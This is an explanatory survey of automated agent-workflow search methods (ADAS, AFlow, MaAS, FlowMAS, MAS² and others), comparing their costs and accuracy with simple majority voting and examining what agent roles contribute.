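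Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, divide automated agent design into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The algorithm can find only workflows that the search space contains. Hu and colleagues let the program write agents as ordinary Python code, which can express any combination of prompts, tools, loops and conditions. Because the search can change prompts and tools along with the order of steps, a gain may come from better roles, better structure or both. Other programs, such as GPTSwarm and G-Designer, learn only which agents read whose messages.

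### Writing new agents from an archive

In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), by Hu and colleagues, a language model called the *meta agent* writes other agents. The program keeps an archive of agents and their scores, which starts with familiar designs such as self-consistency and debate. In each round, the meta agent reads the whole archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes its code. It then reviews its draft twice, checking for mistakes and making sure the design is new. Next, the program runs the new agent on the validation tasks. If the code crashes, the meta agent receives the error message and has up to five attempts to fix it. The program then adds the agent and its score to the archive. The search runs for 25 or 30 rounds.

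In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the agents and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran them. One test was ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out from a few examples how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. In the third round, the meta agent produced a design that makes several attempts, refines them and combines the best, and many later designs built on it. The best agent found writes five solutions and drops those that fail every example. It then collects comments on the rest from a reviewer and three "experts" in efficiency, readability and simplicity, revises each solution up to three times and makes a final choice from the top three.

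If all five solutions pass the first check, this agent makes 41 model calls on one puzzle. Its code also tries to remove repetition from the reviewers' comments by splitting them into separate words, deleting the duplicates and joining the rest in arbitrary order, so the model that revises the solution reads a scrambled list of words. The search kept this design because it scored well, but a score doesn't show which parts of a workflow contribute to it.

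### Editing workflows in a tree

An archive that grows with every round becomes hard for a model to use. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) blame this for the weak results they got from ADAS. Their program, *AFlow*, organises the record differently, using a variant of *Monte Carlo tree search*, a technique best known from game-playing programs. The technique repeatedly picks a promising position, extends it by one move, estimates how good the result is, and passes the estimate back up the tree. In AFlow, a position is a complete workflow and a move is one edit to it.

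AFlow also narrows the search space by fixing the model, the output format and the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The search can change only the prompts and the code that connects the steps. AFlow supplies a small library of *operators*, ready-made steps such as generating an answer, reviewing and revising it, choosing among several answers, writing and running a Python program, or running tests.

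Each round has four steps, and the invented parcel-shipping task from the first section can illustrate them. The designer has 200 shipping problems with known answers, of which AFlow sets aside 40 for validation. After a few rounds, four workflows are candidates for the next edit, namely the three best so far and the blank template that every search starts from:

| Workflow | Validation score | Chance of selection |
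|---|---|---|
| Planner, solver, checker | 56% | 44% |
| Three solvers and a vote | 55% | 31% |
| Planner, solver | 53% | 17% |
| Blank template (one call) | 50% | 9% |

*Selection.* The chance of selecting workflow $i$ among $n$ candidates is

$$P(i)=\mu\,\frac1n+(1-\mu)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i-s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha(s_j-s_{\max})}}$$

where $s_i$ is its score in percentage points and $s_{\max}$ the best score. With $\mu=0.2$, a fifth of the probability goes to all candidates equally, and the rest favours high scores, more strongly the larger $\alpha$ is (here 0.4). The planner–solver–checker team therefore gets $0.05+0.8\times0.485=0.44$. The blank template always remains a candidate, so that the search can start afresh if the best workflows turn out to be a dead end. Suppose the draw falls on the three solvers.

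In the expansion step, a strong model, which Zhang, Xiang and colleagues call the optimiser, reads the workflow's code, the earlier edits and their results, and a log of questions the workflow got wrong. Suppose adding two more solvers lowered the score to 54%, and most of the logged mistakes are in arithmetic. The optimiser is allowed only one change, so it adds a step that computes the total with a Python program and enters the result in the vote.

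In the evaluation step, the new workflow runs five times on the 40 validation problems and gets 24, 25, 23, 26 and 24 right. That is 122 out of 200, or 61%.

The program records under the three-solver workflow that this edit raised the score from 55% to 61%, and it adds the edited workflow to the list of candidates. In the next round, the edited workflow has a 70% chance of being selected. The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best scores stop improving.

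Zhang, Xiang and colleagues publish the record of a search on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The score rose from 48.7% for the blank template to 52.4% when the optimiser added the Python step, to 52.8% with a choice among several solutions, and to 55.1% with an additional, more detailed solution. Three other edits scored zero, presumably because the code didn't run. Luck also had a large effect on the scores. Starting from the workflow with 52.4%, the optimiser proposed the same edit, word for word, in three rounds, and the resulting workflows scored 52.8%, 47.2% and 52.4%.

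The workflows that AFlow finds look fairly similar. The best one for multi-hop questions generates three answers, picks one and shortens it to the format that the benchmark expects. The best one for programming writes three programs, picks one, tests it and repairs it if the test fails. When Zhang, Xiang and colleagues removed the operators, the optimiser still produced a workflow with three solutions and a final comparison. The search tends to rediscover the idea behind self-consistency and add a tool or a formatting step.

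### A different team for each question

ADAS and AFlow each return one workflow for a kind of task, such as school mathematics, so every question of that kind goes through the same steps. This wastes tokens on easy questions and works badly on mixed sets of tasks. MaAS, the method proposed in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), instead learns a probability distribution over workflows and draws one from it for each new question.

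MaAS arranges its operators in layers. A small neural network, the *controller*, reads the question and scores each operator for the first layer. The program selects operators from the highest score down until their total passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and the scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two operators run. If one operator scores 0.8, it runs alone. The controller then does the same for the next layer, given the choices so far. One of the operators ends the process, so an easy question can be answered after a single call.

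During training, the program draws several workflows for a question whose answer it knows, runs them and gives workflow $k$ the weight

$$m_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i}-\lambda\,\frac{C_k}{\sum_i C_i}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the workflow produces the right answer and $C_k$ is its token cost. Take two workflows that both answer correctly ($p=1$), one with 1,000 tokens and one with 9,000, and let $\lambda=0.5$. Their weights are $0.5-0.05=0.45$ and $0.5-0.45=0.05$, so the controller learns to prefer the cheap one for questions like this. If only the expensive workflow had been right, its weight would be 0.55 and the other's −0.05. Numbers like these can't improve a prompt, so for the operators themselves a language model reads the results and proposes changes to their prompts, temperature or inner steps.

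Choosing a workflow for each question seems to help on mixed tasks. In *FlowMAS*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 23 types of reasoning task, some of which did not appear in training. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, AFlow, which uses a single workflow, got 43.7% right. MaAS and the paper's own method, FlowMAS, both build a workflow for each question, and they got 60.0% and 69.0% right, respectively.

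### Training a model to design the team

MaAS's controller is a small network that chooses from a fixed menu. A language model can also do this job and is often trained for it with *reinforcement learning*. As the orchestrator, the model proposes a team for a question, the program runs the team, and training makes choices that led to good results more likely. *FlowSteer* (2026) describes such an orchestrator, which picks operators one at a time from a library and is trained with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO).

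GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose the orchestrator proposes four teams and only one answers correctly. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful team is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. Training raises the probability of the choices behind the successful team and lowers that of the others, in proportion to these differences divided by their standard deviation. This doesn't require knowing the best possible team. If all four teams succeed, none is better than average, and the orchestrator learns nothing from the question unless the reward also depends on cost.

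FlowMAS takes its training method from drug discovery, where chemists want a variety of promising molecules and not just one. A *generative flow network* builds a workflow step by step, adding an operator or a connection each time, and training aims at

$$P(W)\propto R(W),\qquad R(W)=\max(0,\ \text{score}-\lambda\cdot\text{cost})$$

A workflow with a reward of 0.8 should thus come up twice as often as one with 0.4, whereas a search for the maximum would discard the second. Only finished workflows get a score, so the network has little to guide its early steps, and Wang, Liang and colleagues add smaller rewards along the way. One is for building structures that the network has rarely seen. Another is higher when the messages that feed into a step differ from one another, and when together they resemble the correct answer more closely than expected from the separate messages. Without these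 extra rewards, accuracy on HumanEval fell from 69.6% to 62.8%.

All the methods so far finish their search before anyone uses the team, or at least fix each question's workflow before running it. *MAS²* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can also change the team while it is working. It divides the design among three small language models. The *generator* writes a workflow for the question, the *implementor* assigns a model to each role, and the *rectifier* monitors the run. If a step fails or the run exceeds its budget, the rectifier edits the workflow, for instance by replacing a tool or rewriting a prompt, and the run continues from there. A plausible wrong answer doesn't trigger the rectifier, because the program has no correct answer to compare it with during use. Even so, removing the rectifier lowered the score by 3.5 points on the programming benchmark MBPP and by 6.6 points on MATH.

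To train these models, the program has the generator write four workflows for a question and the implementor fill in each one twice. A run that fails gets a reward of 0. A run that succeeds gets the average cost of all runs divided by its own cost, so a success at half the average cost gets a reward of 2. The value of each decision is the average reward of the runs that followed from it. For example, a workflow that led to rewards of 2 and 0 has a value of 1, and one that led to 0.5 and 0 has a value of 0.25. The generator is then trained to prefer the first workflow, and the difference of 0.75 determines how strongly this pair counts in training.

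### What a search costs

A search tests every workflow it tries on every validation task, and each test costs money. Hu and colleagues spent about $500 in OpenAI fees on one ADAS search on ARC and about $300 on each of the other subjects, mostly to test the candidates. AFlow is cheaper. Another team paid about $44 for an AFlow search with the recommended settings, according to *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025).

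Wang, Liang and colleagues measured four methods on HumanEval with the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table separates the tokens used to find or train the workflow from the tokens used to run it on the test problems.

| Method | Tokens for search or training | Tokens for the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.5 million | 97.5 million | 59.5% |
| AFlow | 6.3 million | 13.7 million | 65.1% |
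| MaAS | 0.2 million | 1.2 million | 62.7% |
| FlowMAS | 0.4 million | 0.9 million | 69.6% |

The methods that choose a workflow for each question use far fewer resources on both counts. They learn from each training question as they go, whereas AFlow tests every candidate five times on the validation set. A larger search space raises token use and lowers accuracy. When Wang, Liang and colleagues doubled the number of operators from 10 to 20, adding useless ones such as a critic of rhetorical style and a storyteller, AFlow's search rose to 14.3 million tokens. Accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points for AFlow, MaAS and FlowMAS.

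Papers often advertise what a workflow costs to run but leave out the cost of finding it. According to Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, a workflow found by AFlow let the cheap model DeepSeek-V2.5 match a single call to GPT-4o on HumanEval at 4.55% of the cost, or 3 cents instead of 64 for the whole test set of 131 problems. If the search had cost $44, as the other team's did, it would take about 9,500 similar problems to recover the money. Changing the model may also require a new search. On HumanEval, GPT-4o mini scored 94.7% with the workflow AFlow had found for it, but only 90.8% with the one found for DeepSeek, slightly less than with self-consistency (91.6%).

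### The gains that the papers report

The people who invented these methods produced these results, and they also chose and ran the baselines. The results from 2024 and early 2025 are now mostly of historical interest because the models tested are several generations old.

Hu and colleagues report large gains for ADAS with GPT-3.5 on some subjects and small ones on others. On grade-school mathematics in several languages, the best agent they found got 53.4% right, against 39.0% for debate and 28.2% for self-consistency with five samples. On graduate-level science questions, ADAS got 34.6% and self-consistency got 30.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The methods used very different numbers of model calls, at least on ARC, where the best agent makes up to 41. That agent solved 13.7% of the ARC puzzles, and self-consistency solved 8.0%. The test set had 60 puzzles, and Hu and colleagues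 chose their top agents by test score, which favours agents that scored well by chance.

A control experiment adds to the doubts. A search that started with an empty archive found a mathematics agent that scored 67.5%, compared with 53.4% for the search that started with known designs. Hu and colleagues suggest that an empty archive encourages broader exploration, but two searches could also differ this much by chance. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues later ran ADAS with GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks, where it averaged 67.2%, less than a single call to the same model (72.8%). They were promoting a rival method, but Wang, Liang and colleagues found the same ordering with that model two years later (69.6% for ADAS and 71.5% for a single call).

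AFlow averaged 80.3% over those six benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, compared with 76.0% for self-consistency with five answers. The largest gain was on MBPP (83.4% against 73.6%) and the smallest on GSM8K (93.5% against 92.7%). Zhang, Xiang and colleagues did not give the two methods equal budgets, but on HumanEval self-consistency cost 3.5 times as much to run as AFlow's workflow and scored 3.1 points lower. By the rule for unequal budgets, this result favours the workflow if the cost of the search is left out.

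Some of AFlow's gain over the self-consistency vote may come from tools that the vote lacked. On MBPP, AFlow's workflow could run its program on the first test case and repair it after a failure, and on MATH it could calculate in Python. GPT-4o mini also ran at temperature 0, where a model nearly always chooses the most probable next word. If the vote used that setting too, its five answers would have been almost identical and voting would have added little. This may be why self-consistency beat a single step-by-step answer by only 1.3 points on average.

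The headline results for MaAS compare it with other multi-agent systems, not with voting. Zhang, Niu and colleagues report that it outperformed both hand-made and automatic systems by 0.54% to 11.82%, at 6% to 45% of their running costs. This is good evidence for choosing MaAS over other teams, but voting could still perform as well at a lower cost.

FlowMAS, from September 2026, has the most recent results. Wang, Liang and colleagues compared it with 15 baselines on the same six benchmarks and three models.

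| Model | Single call | Self-consistency | AFlow | MaAS | FlowMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.5 | 60.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.5 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 79.1 | 80.8 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

FlowMAS has the highest average with every model, but its lead over self-consistency shrinks from 10.5 points with the weakest model to 6.2 with the strongest. The comparison of token use covers other teams but not self-consistency, so we can't tell whether the vote had an equal budget. The vote was also weak because every method ran at a temperature of 0.2. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, self-consistency raised accuracy only from 75.6% to 77.5%, while FlowMAS reached 86.2%. Bay and Yearick's vote, with many more attempts, reached 87% with the slightly older Llama-3-8B. A properly sampled vote might therefore have removed most of FlowMAS's lead on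 GSM8K.

MAS² is harder to judge, because its implementor can choose among five models for each role, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran self-consistency only with GPT-4o. MAS² won on all seven benchmarks, by 0.7 points on HumanEval (97.0% against 96.3%) and by 22.9 on the multi-hop questions of HotpotQA (89.3% against 66.4%). On Bamboogle, which also has multi-hop questions, self-consistency cost more than 25 times as much as MAS² and scored 12.8 points lower. Self-consistency therefore had a large enough budget, but it ran on an expensive model, while MAS² could give the easy parts to cheap ones. Self-consistency with a cheaper model, or with whichever model suits the benchmark, would have been a better test. On MBPP, for example, MAS² scored 85.1% and self-consistency with GPT-4o 75.1%, but QwQ-32B, another model in the pool, scored 82.2% by itself in a single call.

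MAS² scored between 0.4 and 3.9 points higher than the best other team on each benchmark, and its advantage over a strong single model was similar. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added newer models to the pool without retraining MAS². With Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 mini available, it solved 88.6% of the MATH problems for $2.22, while GPT-5 mini alone solved 87.3% for $1.22. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini available instead, it solved 90.6% for $16.14.

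## Do the structures found by search beat simple voting?

The people who invented these search programs also ran most of the comparisons that favour them. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, ran six such programs on the same tasks and models. They compared each with self-consistency, in the form of a majority vote over five independent answers. Their six frameworks, as they call them, include ADAS, AFlow and MaAS. The other three are new here:

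- *DyLAN* gives four agents different roles, has a model rank them and keeps the best two for the next round.
- *MAS-Zero* answers each question in four standard ways, redesigns the team five more times and has a verifier choose among the nine results.
- *MAS-Orchestra* trains a model with reinforcement learning to hand each question to ready-made agents, such as a debate.

Jwalapuram and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and open model GPT-OSS-120B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as base models. They chose recent, difficult benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), HLE-Maths (the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which are hard even for specialists), SWE-bench Lite (a selection of real software problems) and BrowseComp-Plus. Frameworks that search or train did so on 32 validation tasks per benchmark. Results were averaged over three runs,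 except for expensive models, which were run once.

The table shows averages over all models and frameworks, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated from the published results. The last column gives the median cost of a framework as a multiple of the cost of voting.

| Benchmark | One call | Vote of five | Frameworks | Cost relative to vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.8% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 1.1 |
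| HLE-Maths | 16.8% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 31.0% | 35.7% | 24.6% | 0.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 73.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 1.9 |

On average, the frameworks did not beat the vote on any of the four. Averaged over all the tasks in the study, ADAS, AFlow and MAS-Zero did worse than a single call. AFlow beat the vote in only one of its 18 combinations of model and benchmark, by 83.3% to 83.1%. DyLAN, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra came closer, scoring 1 to 3 points below the vote.

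Jwalapuram and colleagues say that the vote often did better at less than a tenth of the cost. That is true in some cases. On BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5, MAS-Zero scored 71.6% for $1,370, while the vote scored 83.9% for $67. But only about one framework result in seven cost more than ten times as much as the vote, and most of those came from MAS-Zero. These costs also include the search, which is spread over only 166 to 268 test questions. If the same workflow were used on 50,000 questions, the search would add very little to the cost of each.

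The previous sections' rule for unequal budgets helps sort the individual results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found costs for 105 comparisons, three of which involve a hand-designed team. In 51, the vote was at least as accurate as the team and cheaper, so the team had no advantage. In another 28, the vote was at least as accurate but cost more, which shows little about which method is better. In 19, the team was more accurate but cost more, and some of those gains might disappear if the vote had more samples. In the remaining 7, the team was both more accurate and cheaper. One of these was the hand-designed team, and the frameworks' leads in the other six were mostly small.

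Jwalapuram and colleagues report voting's best observed score across the six frameworks' test set-ups, not its average, which favours voting. The highest of six noisy scores lies on average about 1.3 standard deviations above their mean, so some of the searched structures' losses of a point or two could be artefacts. The 11-point gap on SWE-bench Lite is too large to explain this way, but voting is hard to define there because two correct repairs of the same bug rarely match word for word.

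Paying for a better model was much better value than paying for a better team. On GPQA-Diamond, one call per question to GPT-5 scored 87.1% for $7.24, while DyLAN with GPT-4o scored 53.0% for $7.90.

### The gains on hard mathematics

The main exception is HLE-Maths with the two strongest models. With GPT-5, five of the six frameworks beat the vote's 33.9%. MAS-Zero reached 38.2% but cost $1,288 against the vote's $116, and MAS-Orchestra reached 37.6% for $147. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MaAS scored 34.5% for $249 and the vote scored 26.2% for $244. This is the most convincing win for a framework in the study because the budgets were nearly equal, but it rests on a single run of 168 questions and a difference of 14 correct answers.

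Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a complicated team helps only if the model is already good enough to use it. GPT-4o solved 4.6% of these problems in one call, and no framework improved on that. Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold can't explain the difference between the models, because all four models scored well below 45% on their own.

Voting is also a weak baseline on such questions, because it tends to return a wrong answer when most samples are wrong. An agent that reads several solutions can choose a correct answer that only a minority reached, if it recognises the sound argument. For HLE-Maths only, Jwalapuram and colleagues also gave MaAS an operator that writes and runs Python programs. The vote had no such operator, so part of MaAS's 8 points may come from running code.

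### A task made for teams

Public benchmarks may be the wrong place to look for the benefits of teamwork, because most were designed for a single model. Jwalapuram and colleagues therefore built *Synthetic Multi-Hop Financial Reasoning*, a task with obvious opportunities to divide the work. A program generates each problem from real share prices. The problem contains 30-day price tables for several companies, some of them irrelevant, and a list of trades by two to six investors. Each investor has one trade still open, and the model must work out which investor could be the first (or last) to complete theirs and reach a given profit.

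In their example, George, Kevin and Michael have sold Nvidia shares that they have yet to buy, and each wants a profit of at least 1% on all their trades. George sold 64 shares at $184.84. George's completed trades cost $52,627 and earned $957. The highest price $p$ that George can pay follows from

$$957 + 64\,(184.84 - p) = 0.01\,(52{,}627 + 64p),$$

which gives $p = 189.67$. The same calculation gives $181.82 for Michael and $165.97 for Kevin. The price table shows that Nvidia was cheap enough for George from 29 December and for Michael from 20 January, but never for Kevin, so the answer is George. Each investor's calculation depends on a chain of earlier steps, but the investors don't depend on each other until the last comparison.

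The researchers also designed a team by hand for this task, following Anthropic's advice on when to use several agents. One agent reads the question and writes down, in a fixed format, the investors' names, the target and the rule for choosing the winner, without doing any arithmetic. An ordinary Python program then runs one chain of agents per investor, all at the same time. In each chain, an extractor finds the investor's trades and prices, and a calculator works out the profit so far and the price required. According to the project page by Lin, Li and colleagues, a second extractor then looks up the dates on which the share traded at that price. Finally, the program compares the dates and names the winner.

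These are the results with GPT-5 on 588 problems:

| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 48.5% | $147 |
| Vote of five | 57.0% | $478 |
| ADAS | 20.2% | $427 |
| MAS-Zero | 33.8% | $9,239 |
| MaAS | 54.5% | $795 |
| AFlow | 56.9% | $901 |
| DyLAN | 61.3% | $1,190 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 63.0% | $910 |
| Hand-designed team | 96.5% | $555 |

With GPT-OSS-120B, the hand-designed team also beat the vote, by 36.1% to 26.1%, and cost about a third as much. With GPT-4o it did about the same as the vote (22.6% against 22.1%), because that model kept making mistakes in finding and calculating numbers, which better organisation can't fix. The automatic frameworks gained at most 6 points with GPT-5 and 7 with GPT-OSS-120B. The GPT-5 gain is hard to interpret because the project page gives 49.1% for the vote instead of 57.0%, a difference larger than the gain itself. The 96.5% result (96.7%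 on the project page) is well above both figures for the vote.

The hand-designed team did so well because it splits the problem into its natural parts. Each agent has one short job and sees only the numbers it needs, and the program can't leave out an investor or mix up two dates. AFlow's final workflow for GPT-4o, by contrast, gave the entire problem to the model three times and combined the answers. If the model tends to make a mistake somewhere in a long chain of steps, repeating the whole chain three times does little to fix that.

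The designers had a large advantage, though, because they had written the task, and their team goes through much the same steps as the program that computes the correct answers. Few real tasks come with such a procedure. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable structure exists and that the six frameworks failed to find it from 16 validation problems. It doesn't show that automatic search can't find one.

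It also doesn't show that separate agents were necessary. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes the gap to external tools and verifiers that the single model lacked. The published design supports only part of this explanation, since the calculator is a language model and the code handles only the coordination and the final comparison. A single agent could follow the same steps, one investor after another, with the same code around it. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 40 points comes from the decomposition and how much from having several agents. Protecting each agent from a long text can't have mattered much, because the researchers estimate that the problems average about 4,300 tokens, although their description of the extractor mentions more than 50,000.

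### What the generated workflows do

Jwalapuram and colleagues then inspected 14 final AFlow workflows, covering three models and five tasks. Seven ran the same prompt three times and aggregated the answers, which is self-consistency with three samples. Four of those seven scored lower than self-consistency with five samples.

This result is less surprising given that the researchers gave AFlow only three operators: a plain call, a step-by-step answer and an aggregation step. It lacked the operators for writing and testing programs, which probably produced much of the gain that its inventors reported. Without them, the search could only generate and combine answers, so it had little to discover besides voting.

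DyLAN's four agents were meant to contribute different expertise, but they agreed unanimously straight away in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and in over 90% with GPT-5, so they usually had nothing to discuss. Changing their roles made no visible difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a team of four identical "assistants" scored 54.4% and a team with a physicist, a chemist and a biologist scored 53.4%, a difference of less than two questions.

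In MAS-Zero, the verifier reads nine candidate answers in the order the program produced them. GPT-4o chose the first, a simple step-by-step answer, in more than 45% of cases. The last five, which come from the redesigned teams and take most of the work to produce, were chosen less than 15% of the time in total, so the redesigns rarely affected the final answer. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards whatever comes first, but the counts alone don't prove it. The verifier may take the first answer when all nine agree, or the redesigned teams may have been no better. Shuffling the candidates would show whether their order matters.

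ADAS searches didn't improve steadily. On GPQA-Diamond, the validation score often peaked early and then fell. The validation set had 32 questions, so each was worth about 3 points, and much of the change in score must be luck. Among the designs that ADAS tried, those with a self-consistency step averaged 82.2%, 1.3 points above the overall mean. More specialised forms of coordination added almost nothing.

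MaAS trains its controller to prefer workflows that are accurate and cheap. With a strong model, accuracy becomes a weaker training signal, because when all four workflows sampled for a question are right, each gets the same accuracy credit, a quarter, and only their costs differ. On BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5, where costs differ a lot, the controller learned to do as little as possible. Single direct calls made up 74% of the steps it activated, and it made 1.4 calls per question. On GPQA-Diamond, where costs differ little, it hardly learned anything and spread about six calls per question fairly evenly over its operators. Jwalapuram and colleagues count both as failures, but relying mostly on single calls seems sensible on BrowseComp-Plus, where one call to GPT-5 scored 83.3%, almost as much as the vote.

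MAS-Orchestra almost always used a debate or *Reflexion*, in which one agent criticises and revises its own answer, and practically never chose a single answer or a vote. Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that it ignores how difficult a task is, because it chose debate more often on GPQA-Diamond (85%) than on the harder HLE-Maths (79%). But it chose debate only 29% of the time on the financial task, so its choices do vary by task, though not in a way that saves money.

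### Why the inventors found gains

Three months after this study, AFlow and MaAS still beat self-consistency on six benchmarks with all three models in Wang and colleagues' FlowMAS experiments, described in the previous section. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

The tasks differ from those in method papers, which mostly use school mathematics, short programming exercises and reading questions. A small model often fails on these through slips, which a second attempt, a test run or a better answer format can fix. GPT-4o fails on HLE-Maths because it can't do the mathematics. Jwalapuram and colleagues also kept the frameworks' default settings and, to save money, cut ADAS's search from 30 rounds to between 5 and 15 in several cases where GPT-5 or GPT-4o made it expensive. They acknowledge that more tuning for each task might have found better teams, though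 it would also have cost more.

Baselines differ too, and the previous section described what put voting at a disadvantage in the AFlow, FlowMAS and MAS² papers. The inventors of ADAS confirmed to Jwalapuram and colleagues that they had run every candidate on the test set and reported the best, so luck probably raised the published scores.

MAS-Orchestra's results depended heavily on the setting. It beat a sampled baseline by an average of 8.9 points over five comparisons in the paper that introduced it, but lost to the vote by an average of 2.4 points over fourteen comparisons in the later study. The two papers share several authors, who knew the system well and had no obvious reason to handicap it. However, the papers used different benchmarks and models, so we can't separate the effect of the tasks from that of the method in the 11-point difference.

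All four base models date from 2024 or 2025, and the study's results don't make clear whether newer models would benefit more or less from working in teams. The results on hard mathematics suggest that teams work only when the base model is capable enough, so newer models should benefit more. The analysis of MaAS suggests the opposite, because a search has nothing to learn from when the model already gets nearly everything right. Both could be true if teams help only on problems that are difficult for the model but not hopeless. Jwalapuram and colleagues also left out work that depends on live tools or a complex computing environment, and they limit their conclusions about useless structure to tasks that are mainly reasoning.

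## What does a role add: a name, a procedure, a tool or a different model?

DyLAN's team of a physicist, a chemist and a biologist did no better than a team of identical "assistants", as the previous section described. The two teams differed only in what the prompts called the agents, and a role can involve much more than that. The checker in the parcel-shipping team from the first section can illustrate five different things that designers call a role:

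- *A job title.* The checker's prompt now begins "You are a senior freight auditor", and nothing else changes.
- *A procedure.* The instructions list the steps: recompute the total by a second method, compare every surcharge with the price list, and confirm that no parcel is over its carrier's weight limit.
- *A tool or data of its own.* Only the checker can run Python or look up the carriers' current surcharges.
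- *A separate context.* The checker reads the parcel list and the proposed total but not the solver's working, so a mistake in the working can't mislead it.
- *A different model.* The checker runs on a Claude model while the planner and solver run on a GPT model.

A role's name adds no facts about the task, so it can only lead the model to use something it already knows. A procedure adds a method, which helps if the model wouldn't have used it by itself. A tool can provide facts that the task description lacks. Giving an agent a separate context removes information, which helps when that information is misleading. A different model has different knowledge and makes different mistakes. The designer can also let the checker decide something, such as when the team submits its answer. The next section covers such decision rights and whether agents keep to their roles at all.

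One agent can have a title, follow a procedure and use a tool, so only a separate context or a different model requires a second agent. A single conversation can imitate most same-model teams with little loss. Agents working in parallel with separate contexts can also come up with overlapping ideas, as they often did on creative tasks in *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*. A single agent with the same instructions could see its earlier ideas and avoid repeating them, and asking it for several ideas in one pass produced the most variety.

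### Agents with the jobs of a company

Early agent teams took their roles from human organisations. CAMEL (2023) had two agents talk to each other in assigned roles, with opening instructions designed to keep them cooperating without a human. MetaGPT and ChatDev (both released in 2023 and presented at conferences in 2024) organised their agents like a software company. MetaGPT has roles such as product manager, architect and engineer, while ChatDev has designers, programmers and testers that talk to each other in a fixed series of steps. These roles combine a title, instructions and a place in the workflow, so the performance of the whole system doesn't show which of the three helped.

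Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symphony-Coord* that fixed roles are too coarse. Two agents with the title "programmer" may be good at different things, and a fixed assignment stays the same when the tasks change or an agent stops working well. Their system learns from experience which agent should do each subtask. A program shortlists agents that match the subtask's description and have been successful and reliable. It predicts how well each would do, adds a bonus for uncertainty so that rarely tried agents get a chance, and gives the subtask to the agent with the highest total. Afterwards it updates its predictions.

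This system beat the strongest other team by an average of 1.0 to 4.7 points across three benchmarks, depending on the models. Agents earn part of their reward for agreeing with the answer that won the team's vote, so if most of them share a mistake, the program learns to prefer those who make it. Guan and colleagues therefore limit this part of the reward.

### Titles, procedures and tools, tested separately

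Orogat and colleagues tested several kinds of role one at a time in MAFBench, their collection of benchmarks for agent frameworks. GPT-4o mini had to write a program for each of five data-science tasks, and they scored the program's predictions. The program predicts a number in one task and sorts records into classes, such as star ratings on Yelp, in the other four.

The experiment tested five versions of the prompt, one with no role label and four with different labels (data scientist, researcher, data analyst and engineer). It tested each version under four conditions: the model received no further help, wrote its own plan first, followed a procedure written by experts, or had a tool that describes the data, for example which columns have missing values.

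The score for the classification tasks is *F1*, which combines precision and recall. Precision $P$ is the share of the program's positive predictions that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the actual positives that it finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On the WiFi task, the expert procedure without a label had a precision of 53% and a recall of 90%, so its F1 is $2\times53\times90/143\approx67$. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a program can't get a high score by answering "yes" every time. With more than two classes, the usual method is to average the F1 scores of the classes.

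These are the F1 scores without any role label:

| Task | Nothing further | Own plan | Expert procedure | Data-profile tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.0 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 42.0 | 96.0 | 40.8 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.0 | 94.6 | 64.6 |

Adding only a label changed F1 by at most half a point on any task, and on the number-prediction task the error was 0.067 with every label and without one. The model probably wrote much the same program each time. Having it write its own plan first made no difference either.

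The expert procedure raised F1 on Yelp from 41.9 to 96.0 without any label, and to exactly 100 with each of the four labels. A perfect score on a prediction task is suspicious. One of the 184 columns may reveal the rating, or the procedure may have produced a program that mixed test data into its training data. The gain on WiFi, from 37.3 to 67.0, looks more ordinary.

The data-profile tool helped on WiFi, where Orogat and colleagues think the difficulty was knowing the data. It made no difference on Yelp and Volkert, where they think the difficulty was choosing a method. On EU-IT it lowered the score, and they suggest that the profile drew the model towards columns it couldn't use. The WiFi score of 78.6 that they highlight is the best of the five versions with the tool, the one with the "researcher" label. Depending on the label, scores with the tool ranged from 62.0 to 78.6 on WiFi and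 from 18.7 to 32.7 on EU-IT. Labels had no such effect without the tool, so these differences may well be chance.

Each configuration ran only once, with a single agent on a small model from 2024. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about teams, but it suggests why a team with carefully written roles can beat a plain single agent, since the roles may contain good procedures. A fair comparison would give the single agent those procedures too.

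### Several roles in a team, or in one agent

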